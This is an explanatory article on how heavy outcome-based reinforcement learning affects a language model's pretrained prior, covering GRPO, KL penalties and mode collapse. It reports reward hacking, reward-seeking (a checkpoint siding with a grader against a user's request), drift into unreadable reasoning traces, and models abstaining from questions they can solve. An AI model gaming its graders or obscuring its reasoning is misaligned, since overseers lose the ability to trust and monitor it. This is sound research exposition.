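# Whether heavy outcome-based reinforcement learning erodes the pretrained prior

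## The pretrained prior and what reinforcement learning does to it

Large language models learn in two broad stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict text, most of it written by people. In post-training, developers turn that predictor into a system that answers questions, writes code and carries out tasks. Since 2024, reinforcement learning on outcomes has made up a growing part of post-training. The model attempts a problem several times, a checker scores only the final result of each attempt, and the training algorithm updates the network's weights to make the successful attempts more likely.

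Outcome-based reinforcement learning has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. But it gives a correct answer the same reward whether the reasoning is clear or gibberish, and it gives a passed test the same reward whether the code works or the model has tampered with the test. Researchers therefore ask how much of what a model learned from human text survives long training of this kind. Their answers depend a good deal on what they mean by "survives".

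### A distribution over text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Pretraining adjusts the weights so that real text becomes more probable. It minimizes the pretraining loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. Researchers often report the exponential of this loss, called perplexity. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means that on average the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025),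 they came from web pages and e-books, including a good deal of mathematics and code.

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, receives the beginning of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model correctly supplies George W. Bush, then continues with other text that might follow such a sentence on a web page, including mentions of the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

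The pretrained prior is the set of probabilities a base model gives to possible outputs, together with the knowledge, concepts and human-like patterns behind them. These patterns include personas, which are characters with traits and aims that the model can simulate because such characters appear in its training text. According to one account of post-training, the persona selection model, the finished assistant is one such character. The word "prior" comes from statistics, where it means what one believes before seeing the data, which in this case are the rewards.

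Developers usually add other steps between pretraining and outcome-based training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers. In preference training, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns to produce answers that people rate highly. Lambert says that SFT mostly teaches format, that preference training mostly teaches style, and that the newest addition is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, known as "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR).

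### One step of outcome-based reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$. It is a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt, with weights $\theta$. In each training step, the policy receives a prompt, such as a competition problem, and generates several answers, each with a reasoning trace (the text before the final answer, also called a chain of thought). A checker compares each final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The update then raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. The training is "on-policy" because the updated policy itself generates the answers to the next batch of prompts.

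A common algorithm for this is GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. For a prompt $x$ and a group of $G$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_G$ it maximizes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\right]$$

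with

$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage $A_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ minus the mean reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward part of the objective contributes no gradient.

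The ratio $\rho_i$ compares the answer's probability now with its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the policy that wrote it. Clipping limits how far one batch can push. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the objective stops improving once a good answer has become 1.2 times as probable as it was. (Implementations usually apply the ratio and the clip token by token.)

The last term, the KL penalty, lowers the objective as the policy moves away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen model that is often the one from which reinforcement learning started. The weight $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for a given amount of movement. This term is the only part of the formula that refers to the earlier model, and several later recipes omit it.

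In this standard form, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a correct answer contains a stray Chinese word or a useless detour, training reinforces those too, unless other samples in the batch cancel the effect.

The prior determines which outputs reinforcement learning can reinforce. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes part of its method's success to the base model having seen so much mathematics and code that it could already write plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select among. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this dependence by rewarding small models only for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which began with about a 3.5% chance of producing it, plateaued for 40 steps and then learned it, while Qwen3-1.7B, which began at about 0.5%, never learned it. This is unsurprising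 because a group of eight samples contains at least one success about 25% of the time at the higher rate and about 4% of the time at the lower.

Those two models also differ in size and generation, so the comparison does not isolate the prior. Another arm of the experiment comes closer, because Clay and colleagues changed the prior directly by fine-tuning models before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning succeeded quickly when the fine-tuning had made the quotation more likely and failed when it had suppressed it. They also found that, with partial credit for near misses, training could instil behaviour to which the base model gave almost no probability. So the dependence on the prior is specific to sparse, all-or-nothing rewards, which are the usual kind in outcome-based training. Even with those rewards, the dependence is strongest at the start, because each update changes what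 the policy will sample next.

### KL divergence, entropy and pass@k

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers 50% each and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8+0.1\ln 0.2\approx 0.37$ nats. If the trained policy drops the second answer altogether, the divergence rises only to $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ nats. A policy can therefore lose half of the reference model's behavior with a fairly small divergence, whereas moving all the probability onto an answer that the reference gave 1% produces a divergence of $\ln 100\approx 4.6$ nats. The divergence also adds up over the tokens in an answer, so 0.01 nats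 per token over 5,000 tokens makes 50 nats. Papers report both per-token and per-answer figures, which are easy to confuse.

Entropy describes a single distribution and needs no reference:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi(y)$$

If four next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is $\ln 4\approx 1.39$ nats. If one of them has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.17 nats. Researchers track the average entropy of next-token choices during training. They call a rapid fall entropy collapse, after which the policy samples nearly the same answer each time.

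Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each independent attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

so that $p=0.1$ gives 10% at one attempt, 65% at ten and more than 99.9% at a hundred. Coverage is the share of problems a model solves at least once when it gets many attempts, and researchers measure it by pass@k at large $k$.

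Average pass@$k$ at small $k$ can rise even as a model loses the ability to solve some problems. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each one 10% of the time. After training, the model always solves the first and never solves the second. Pass@1, the usual benchmark score, rises from 10% to 50%, while pass@100 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

### The coin at the end of the level

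A narrower range of answers would matter less if the remaining answers came from the right motives. The prior may matter most for safety through its effect on those motives.

The standard illustration comes from a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recounts that the agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. If the coin is moved, such an agent runs competently past it. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in new situations competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

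The reward in that game was sound, but it could not favour "get the coin" over "go right" because both earned exactly the same in every training level. The outcome depended on which one a network with no pretraining learns more easily. Going right was easier because it takes only a fixed habit, while seeking the coin would have required the network to learn from scratch how to recognize coins.

A pretrained model already represents coins, games, and what people usually mean when they ask for something, and it can use this knowledge to interpret a written instruction before it receives any reward. If the model is already most likely to interpret the task as intended, most of its successful answers will show the intended behaviour, and reinforcement will strengthen that behaviour further. When the evidence fits two hypotheses equally well, the prior decides between them, and a prior learned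 from human text should favour the meaning people intend.

The worry about long training is that small errors in the reward can accumulate. Checkers have gaps: a test suite misses a bug, or a grader scores confident prose too highly. Suppose that behaviour aimed at the intended goal starts out 99 times as probable as behaviour aimed at a proxy, meaning whatever the checker rewards, and that the checker's errors make each update multiply the odds by 1.01 in favour of the proxy. The two are about equally probable after 460 updates, and after 1,000 the proxy is some 210 times as probable. Real networks share weights between behaviours and do not change so tidily, but the example shows that the disagreement depends on whether the reward ever favours the proxy. If it never does, this pressure is absent however long training lasts, but if it does even slightly, the effect grows with the length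 of training unless something such as a KL penalty holds the policy near its starting point (the optimum of the penalized objective is a reweighted version of the reference policy).

Another objection to the argument does not depend on length. Human text is full of exams, inspectors and people who game them. A model that represents what users mean also represents graders and what they like, so it could adopt "do whatever scores well" as a ready-made aim, which the coin agent could not. Although pretraining makes the crude errors less likely, it also makes this more sophisticated one possible.

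Højmark and colleagues call that aim reward-seeking, meaning that a model conditions its behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one of their examples, a user asks a late checkpoint (a copy of the model saved late in training) for a random odd number, while a stray block of metadata mentions a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader and returns 4. Across checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run on OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, they found that the tendency to side with the grader against users or developers grew from early to late. Deference to other authorities stayed comparatively flat. This growth would be expected if the worry were correct, but it comes from one run and doesn't show how much of the tendency would survive safety training.

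### Four meanings of erosion

The claim that reinforcement learning erodes the prior can refer to at least four changes, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The mildest form of erosion is a narrower range of outputs. The trained model produces only some of the outputs the base model could, and produces them more often. Evidence of this would be a trained model that beats its base model at pass@1 but loses to it at pass@$k$ for large $k$ on the same problems. Falling entropy alone is weak evidence, since training is meant to make the model surer of correct answers.

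Researchers can test separately for lost skills and knowledge by comparing the model's scores before and after reinforcement learning on tasks the training didn't cover, such as translation or recalling historical facts. A drop in the score is evidence of loss. The evidence is stronger if neither a different prompt nor a little retraining restores the ability, because a model can still have an ability it doesn't use.

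Language drift is the movement of reasoning traces away from ordinary human language into mixed languages, odd word use or illegible text. It appears in the traces, while the final answers may look entirely normal. Researchers can measure it by asking people whether they can follow the reasoning, or by calculating how improbable the reasoning is under the base model. Drift matters for oversight because it can make the traces unreadable to the people monitoring them.

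The last meaning concerns motives that track reward instead of the intended goal. High scores on the training tasks can't show which motive a model has, because either would produce them. Telling them apart requires a case where the grader rewards something other than what the user or developer wants, as in the moved-coin and odd-number examples. Reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, such as special-casing a test, is suggestive but not conclusive evidence of a reward-seeking motive. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can hack out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader, and that a reward-seeker can behave impeccably while it believes that good behaviour earns a high score.

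These changes can occur separately. A model could keep every fact it learned and still try to satisfy the grader rather than the user, or it could reason in an unreadable mix of languages while working towards exactly what its user asked for.

### How much reinforcement learning there now is

Until recently the question was close to academic, because the second stage was tiny. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining and 5,000 for all of post-training, or about one part in 530. (The post-training drew on outputs from the R1 series of models, so part of the real cost lies elsewhere.)

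The amount of compute used for reinforcement learning varied widely among the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took roughly $6\times10^{23}$ FLOP (arithmetic operations), about 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. The share was under 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Those two models were first trained to imitate reasoning written by stronger models, so their small totals understate how much reinforcement learning contributed to their abilities. OpenAI's o3 used ten times the training compute of its predecessor o1, and Epoch AI interprets "training compute" here as compute for reasoning training.

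In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), the Oxford philosopher Ord points to a chart from xAI's July 2025 launch of Grok 4, which suggests that the company had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. He thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. He also expected easy growth to end soon, since by his estimate reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute when the model is run. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data behind that scaling claim thin.

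Labs have still kept increasing the compute they use for reinforcement learning. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the outside research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last of 2026, pretraining falls from 67% of their compute to 7%, and post-training with reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%. The ratio of post-training to pretraining compute would therefore rise from about 1:13 to nearly 8:1. These figures are partly projected and cover company-wide use, so they do not give the ratio for any single model. The balance is different in smaller open projects. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open model for which pretraining still takes most of the GPU-hours.

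A compute ratio is only a loose guide to how much reinforcement learning changes the prior, because much of the compute goes into generating answers rather than updating weights. Lambert shows figures from one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, in which the median software engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns. An outcome reward gives an attempt like that a single score at the end. Ord estimates that the information available per unit of compute is less than a ten-thousandth of what next-token prediction offers. That seems too little feedback to replace a body of knowledge, but it might be enough to teach a model to stop using parts of it.

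Comparing models with similar pretraining gives some idea of what the second stage of training adds. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

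None of these loss figures can show erosion. Pretraining loss describes the raw pretrained model and does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Finding out what o3 kept of its prior would require testing it after reinforcement learning. Pretrained priors have also improved while reinforcement learning has grown. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that the log perplexity of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

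The leading laboratories disclose very little about how they divide any one model's training compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Ord observes that OpenAI removed the absolute numbers from its best-known charts of o1's training. Companies often treat such training curves as confidential. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on social media that this total includes reinforcement learning. The limit therefore applies to the two stages combined and doesn't show how much compute either used.

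## What theory predicts with and without a KL penalty

Most of the theory about what remains of the base model after reinforcement learning concerns the KL penalty. With the penalty, the distribution that maximizes the objective can be derived exactly, and it is the base model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. Without the penalty, the objective does not include the base model, and what remains of it depends on the path training takes.

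### The optimum of the penalized objective

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the reference policy, here the base model, gives to an answer $y$, and let $r(y)$ be that answer's reward. Training with a KL penalty maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

over probability distributions $\pi$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the maximum in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to 1, so one adds the term $\lambda\left(\sum_y\pi(y)-1\right)$, where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

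$$r(y)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\ln\pi(y)$ gives $\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Exponentiating, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

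A zero derivative does not by itself prove a maximum. The proof comes from rewriting the objective in terms of $\pi^*$, as *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) does:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer. Maximizing reward minus the penalty is therefore equivalent to minimizing this divergence, which matters when the policy cannot reach $\pi^*$.

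If two answers earn the same reward, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the same for both, so the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the base model. If the base model is a thousand times more likely to write a certain correct proof in plain English than in a jumble of languages, the optimal policy is too, however small $\beta$ is. An answer that has zero probability under the base model also stays at zero.

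### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ plays the part of the likelihood, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Their example is a reward equal to the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta=1$, the optimum is then exactly the base model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. In terms of odds,

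$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

At the optimum, the reward counts as evidence only once, however many updates it took to get there. This changes the earlier worry that reward errors accumulate, where a proxy overcame odds of 99 to 1 through many small updates. Suppose the proxy starts at the same odds and earns 0.01 more reward on average, but training includes a KL penalty against a fixed reference. With $\beta=0.01$, the odds shift by a factor of $e^1\approx2.7$, which leaves the intended behaviour about 36 times as probable as the proxy even after a million updates. With $\beta=0.001$, the factor is $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$, and the proxy ends up about 220 times as probable as the intended behaviour. So with a fixed reference, the outcome depends on the size of the reward error relative to $\beta$, and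 the length of training matters only until the policy settles.

The reference has to stay fixed. If developers replace it with the current policy $n$ times, and training reaches the optimum each time, the $e^{r/\beta}$ factors multiply to $e^{nr/\beta}$, as if they had divided $\beta$ by $n$. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, proposes tying the penalty to whichever recent checkpoint generated the training data. Such a penalty limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the base model.

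Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian account does not explain why, in earlier experiments, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The account describes the policy that training aims for, but little about how training gets there. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is also sceptical about the practical value of the penalty. It notes that explicit penalties often change little compared with simply stopping once the policy has moved a chosen distance, and that they raise the measured reward at a given distance without producing more of what the designers wanted.

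### Right-or-wrong rewards

The usual case of right-or-wrong rewards has its own peculiarities. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works through it. If the base model is correct with probability $A$, the optimum is correct with probability

$$\mu=\frac{A\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-A+A\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

His small example has five possible outputs, of which the first three are correct. The formula gives these probabilities:

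| Output | Reward | Base model | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | Limit as β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.176 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.388 | 0.440 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.317 | 0.360 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.060 | 0.00002 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.060 | 0.00002 | 0 |

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base model conditioned on being correct, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Sampling from the base model and discarding every wrong answer would produce the same distribution without any training. The filtered model's divergence from the base model is $-\ln A$, here $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats, the smallest of any distribution that is always correct. If training reached this target, there would be no erosion among correct answers, because the model would keep all of the base model's correct answers in the same proportions.

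At exactly $\beta=0$ this preference disappears, because every distribution over the three correct outputs scores 1, including the filtered model and a policy that always gives output 1. When $\beta$ is small but positive, the preference is weak. The policy that always gives output 1 has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the base model, and the filtered model has 0.69, so the penalty separates them by $1.61\beta$. With $\beta=0.001$ that is 0.0016 of reward, well below the standard error of nearly 0.01 in the average reward of 1,000 answers at a 90% success rate.

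Since a flat objective permits collapse without requiring it, the dynamics of training have to decide. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealized version in which gradient ascent acts directly on the log weights of a few possible outcomes. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and advantage $a_i$, meaning its reward minus the current average, then

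$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

If a policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 40% and 20%, and wrong answers the remaining 40%, both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. The log of their ratio then grows at a rate of $0.16-0.08=0.08$. The more likely answer gains probability relative to the other, even though both earn the same reward, because the policy samples it more often.

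Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable. For right-or-wrong rewards I would qualify that.

In that setting, a correct answer's advantage equals the current error rate, so the drift slows as errors disappear, and training may stop long before one answer has all the probability. The proposed remedy is to divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group. In a grid world with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO concentrated on one region, while the corrected version recovered all four.

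### When the policy cannot represent the target

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a policy with a KL penalty cannot collapse, because the closed-form optimum gives every output a nonzero probability. The premise is correct, but a nonzero probability can still be very small. With graded rewards and $\beta=0.001$, the optimum lowers the probability of an answer that earns 0.99 by a factor of 22,000 relative to one that earns 1. The argument also assumes that the policy reaches the optimum, and Dymetman gives reasons to doubt that it can.

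To sample from the filtered model token by token, a policy would have to multiply the base model's probability for each next token by the chance that the text, continued from there, ends in a correct answer. That chance is difficult to estimate at every token of a hard mathematics problem. Memorizing one correct answer is much easier, since the policy only has to make a single token likely at each position. Dymetman cites earlier results showing that for some base models and some simple checkers, no standard token-by-token model can match the filtered model.

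The result then depends on how the objective ranks the imperfect policies that remain. Dymetman's five-output example includes two such policies. One keeps the three correct outputs in their ideal proportions but errs 7% of the time. The other puts 88% of its probability on output 3 and errs only 2% of the time. The first is 0.44 nats from the base model and the second is 1.22. The second policy's lower error rate gives it 0.05 more reward, and its greater distance adds $0.78\beta$ to its KL penalty, so it scores higher whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.064. A smaller $\beta$ brings the ideal target closer to the filtered model, but it also makes the objective more likely to rank a diverse, slightly wrong policy below a narrower, more accurate one.

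Dymetman then optimizes a tiny model exactly. Its outputs are sequences of three tokens from an alphabet of three, and a sequence is correct if the first token equals the last. The base model is correct about 35% of the time. The trainable policy chooses its third token based only on the second, so the easiest way to be correct is to repeat one token throughout. At $\beta=0.2$ the policy puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that do this. At $\beta=0.1$ it puts 97% on one of them. The filtered model would have given about 49% to the six correct sequences that use more than one token, but the trained policy gives them almost none.

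Dymetman points out that the same restricted family contains policies much closer to the filtered model, but one of the two he computes is correct only 39% of the time, barely better than the base model, and few developers would choose it. In this toy example, the policy gains accuracy by collapsing. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so it does not share this handicap, and Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not as a theorem about large models. However, he reports that collapse can occur even when the policy could represent the target. Starting from the base model with a small $\beta$, gradient ascent reached a nearly deterministic policy before it got near the filtered model. Starting instead from a solution for a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the problem.

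### A one-in-a-million hack

The same formula shows when a KL penalty would suppress a reward hack. Suppose the base model produces a hack with probability one in a million, the hack gets a reward of 1, and everything else gets 0. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the hack's odds by $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$, which raises its probability to about 2%. At $\beta=0.001$, the factor is $e^{1000}$, and the probability is effectively 100%.

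The change between these two values is abrupt. The hack's share is 1% at $\beta\approx0.108$, half at $\beta\approx0.072$ and 99% at $\beta\approx0.054$, so halving $\beta$ takes the hack from rare to nearly universal. The share reaches half when $1/\beta$ equals the log of the base model's odds against the hack, here 13.8. Training with $\beta=0.05$ would produce a share of 99.8%. For the share to stay below half at $\beta=0.001$, the hack's probability under the base model would have to be less than about $10^{-434}$.

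Training may not reach the optimum, because a policy can only reinforce a hack that it has sampled, and at this rate the first success would take about a million attempts. This is less of an obstacle when the same hack works on many prompts, because a run that generates ten million answers would then sample it about ten times.

The example also assumes that no honest answer is rewarded. If the base model solves the problem honestly 30% of the time, the reward multiplies the probabilities of honest solutions and hacks by the same factor, and at the optimum only about one rewarded answer in 300,000 is a hack. If honest solutions instead have a probability of one in a hundred million, hacks outnumber them a hundred to one. The prior therefore protects the intended behaviour when the model can already produce it and the checker rewards both equally. It gives little protection on problems that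 are far too hard for the model, because the model almost never solves them honestly.

### Penalties on tokens and on whole answers

In all of these figures, $\beta$ multiplies the divergence summed over the whole answer. Some implementations average over the tokens instead. If the objective is the answer's reward minus $\beta$ times the average divergence per token, the summed divergence has a weight of only $\beta/T$ for an answer of $T$ tokens. With 5,000 tokens, a stated $\beta$ of 0.1 acts like 0.00002, and the hack that would have settled at 2% takes over completely.

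Whether this happens depends on what else the code averages. GRPO commonly divides the reward term by answer length too, so the two divisions roughly cancel when answers are similar in length. GRPO also divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which is about 0.1 at a success rate of 1%. The scaled rewards are then ten times as large, so a given $\beta$ restrains the policy only a tenth as much. Two papers can therefore use the same $\beta$ but apply penalties of very different effective strength.

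Whether the KL penalty is summed or averaged over tokens also affects which changes it discourages. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) uses a summed penalty and shows that, for a systematic change affecting a fixed fraction of the reasoning, the penalty grows in proportion to the reasoning's length. For example, a habit of odd wording that adds 0.1 nats at each of 5,000 tokens adds 500 nats in total. With $\beta=0.001$, a summed penalty subtracts 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer, while an averaged one subtracts 0.0001. In principle, a summed penalty therefore strongly discourages language drift, even at values of $\beta$ too small to stop a short hack.

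Applying the formula separately at each token does not generally give the optimum for the whole answer. Zhang shows that the product of the token-level targets equals that optimum only when the targets' normalizing constants add up to the same total for every answer.

### Errors that a KL penalty lets through

Designers use KL penalties partly because they know their rewards are imperfect and hope that a policy close to the base model will not exploit the worst errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the measured reward into true usefulness and an error, and proves that this hope can fail when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high measured reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model, while being no more useful than the base model.

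The proof works by shifting a small amount of probability to extremely overrated outputs. Suppose rewards above 1,000 occur one time in a billion under the base model. Raising that to one time in a thousand adds at least about 1 to the average reward and increases the KL divergence by roughly 0.013 nats. If rewards above a million occur with probability $10^{-18}$, raising that to one in a million also adds at least about 1, but increases the divergence by less than 0.00003 nats. Exploiting rarer and larger errors therefore takes less divergence for the same gain in reward. When the error is light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, however, Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy becomes more and more useful as the penalty loosens.

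They tested two open reward models and found rewards that looked light-tailed. They also searched for adversarial token sequences, but using the best one in 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03. Still, they think real errors are probably not independent of usefulness, so the reassuring theorem, which assumes independence, may not apply. The catastrophic theorem doesn't apply to right-or-wrong rewards, because a bounded reward has no extreme values. With rewards between 0 and 1, a divergence of $D$ nats can raise the average reward by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. That limit still allows the one-in-a-million hack, which needs no extreme reward and can appear in every answer at a divergence of 13.8 nats.

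Another difficulty, described by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, is that the reference policy is a base model that only imitates the people who wrote its training text. A good imitator that has seen limited data must assign some probability to actions those people would never take. A policy can therefore have a small KL divergence from the base model but an infinite one from the people it imitates.

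Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, then predicts that the people will seek reward. Both fit all past data equally well, and the second needs only a slightly longer program, so the imitator must give it some weight. A policy that switches to reward-seeking after the event therefore incurs a fixed KL penalty, however long it continues. More training data hardly helps, because there are always simple events that have never happened before.

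Cohen and colleagues also ran a small experiment with Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, because real language models are not ideal Bayesians. A policy played a teacher talking to a student and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. With a KL budget of 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, it learned to say nothing. When both sides were silent, each reply earned a neutral 0.5. Almost all of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, after which the base model also predicted silence. With 10 nats, the policy moved partway toward this behavior. An automated judge preferred the base model's conversations to those of the 20-nat policy 89% of the time. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a rarity of roughly 1 in 22,000, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that share of human conversations looks like this.

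They had first tried an ordinary penalty with a fixed weight and could not tune it. Either the policy found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the policy learned nothing. The abrupt threshold in the hack example would produce this behaviour. The experiment does not test their theory's claim that policies close to the maximum reward tend to be simple. It does show that a KL budget can allow a permanent change of behaviour if the change is easy to continue, so they advise practitioners to think in terms of total KL rather than KL per token.

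A KL penalty can also fail to restore a behaviour that training has suppressed. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, study rewards that give +1 for a correct answer, a negative score for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. As the probability of answering falls towards zero, the gradients of the reward and the KL penalty both shrink towards zero, because they contain the same vanishing factor. The penalty for never answering is also small. If the base model answers 88% of questions, a policy that never answers has a KL divergence from it of $\ln(1/0.12)\approx2.1$ nats, which reduces the reward by about 0.02 at $\beta=0.01$. The divergence in the other direction, from the reference to the policy, would go to infinity, but standard training does not use it.

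The proof assumes that answering every question loses points on average and that the decision to answer depends on a signal shared across prompts. The version for whole texts does not cover ordinary transformers. But in live tests, within ten updates, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could demonstrably still solve. On a before-and-after test, that would look like lost knowledge, although only the model's tendency to answer had changed.

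### One bit per episode

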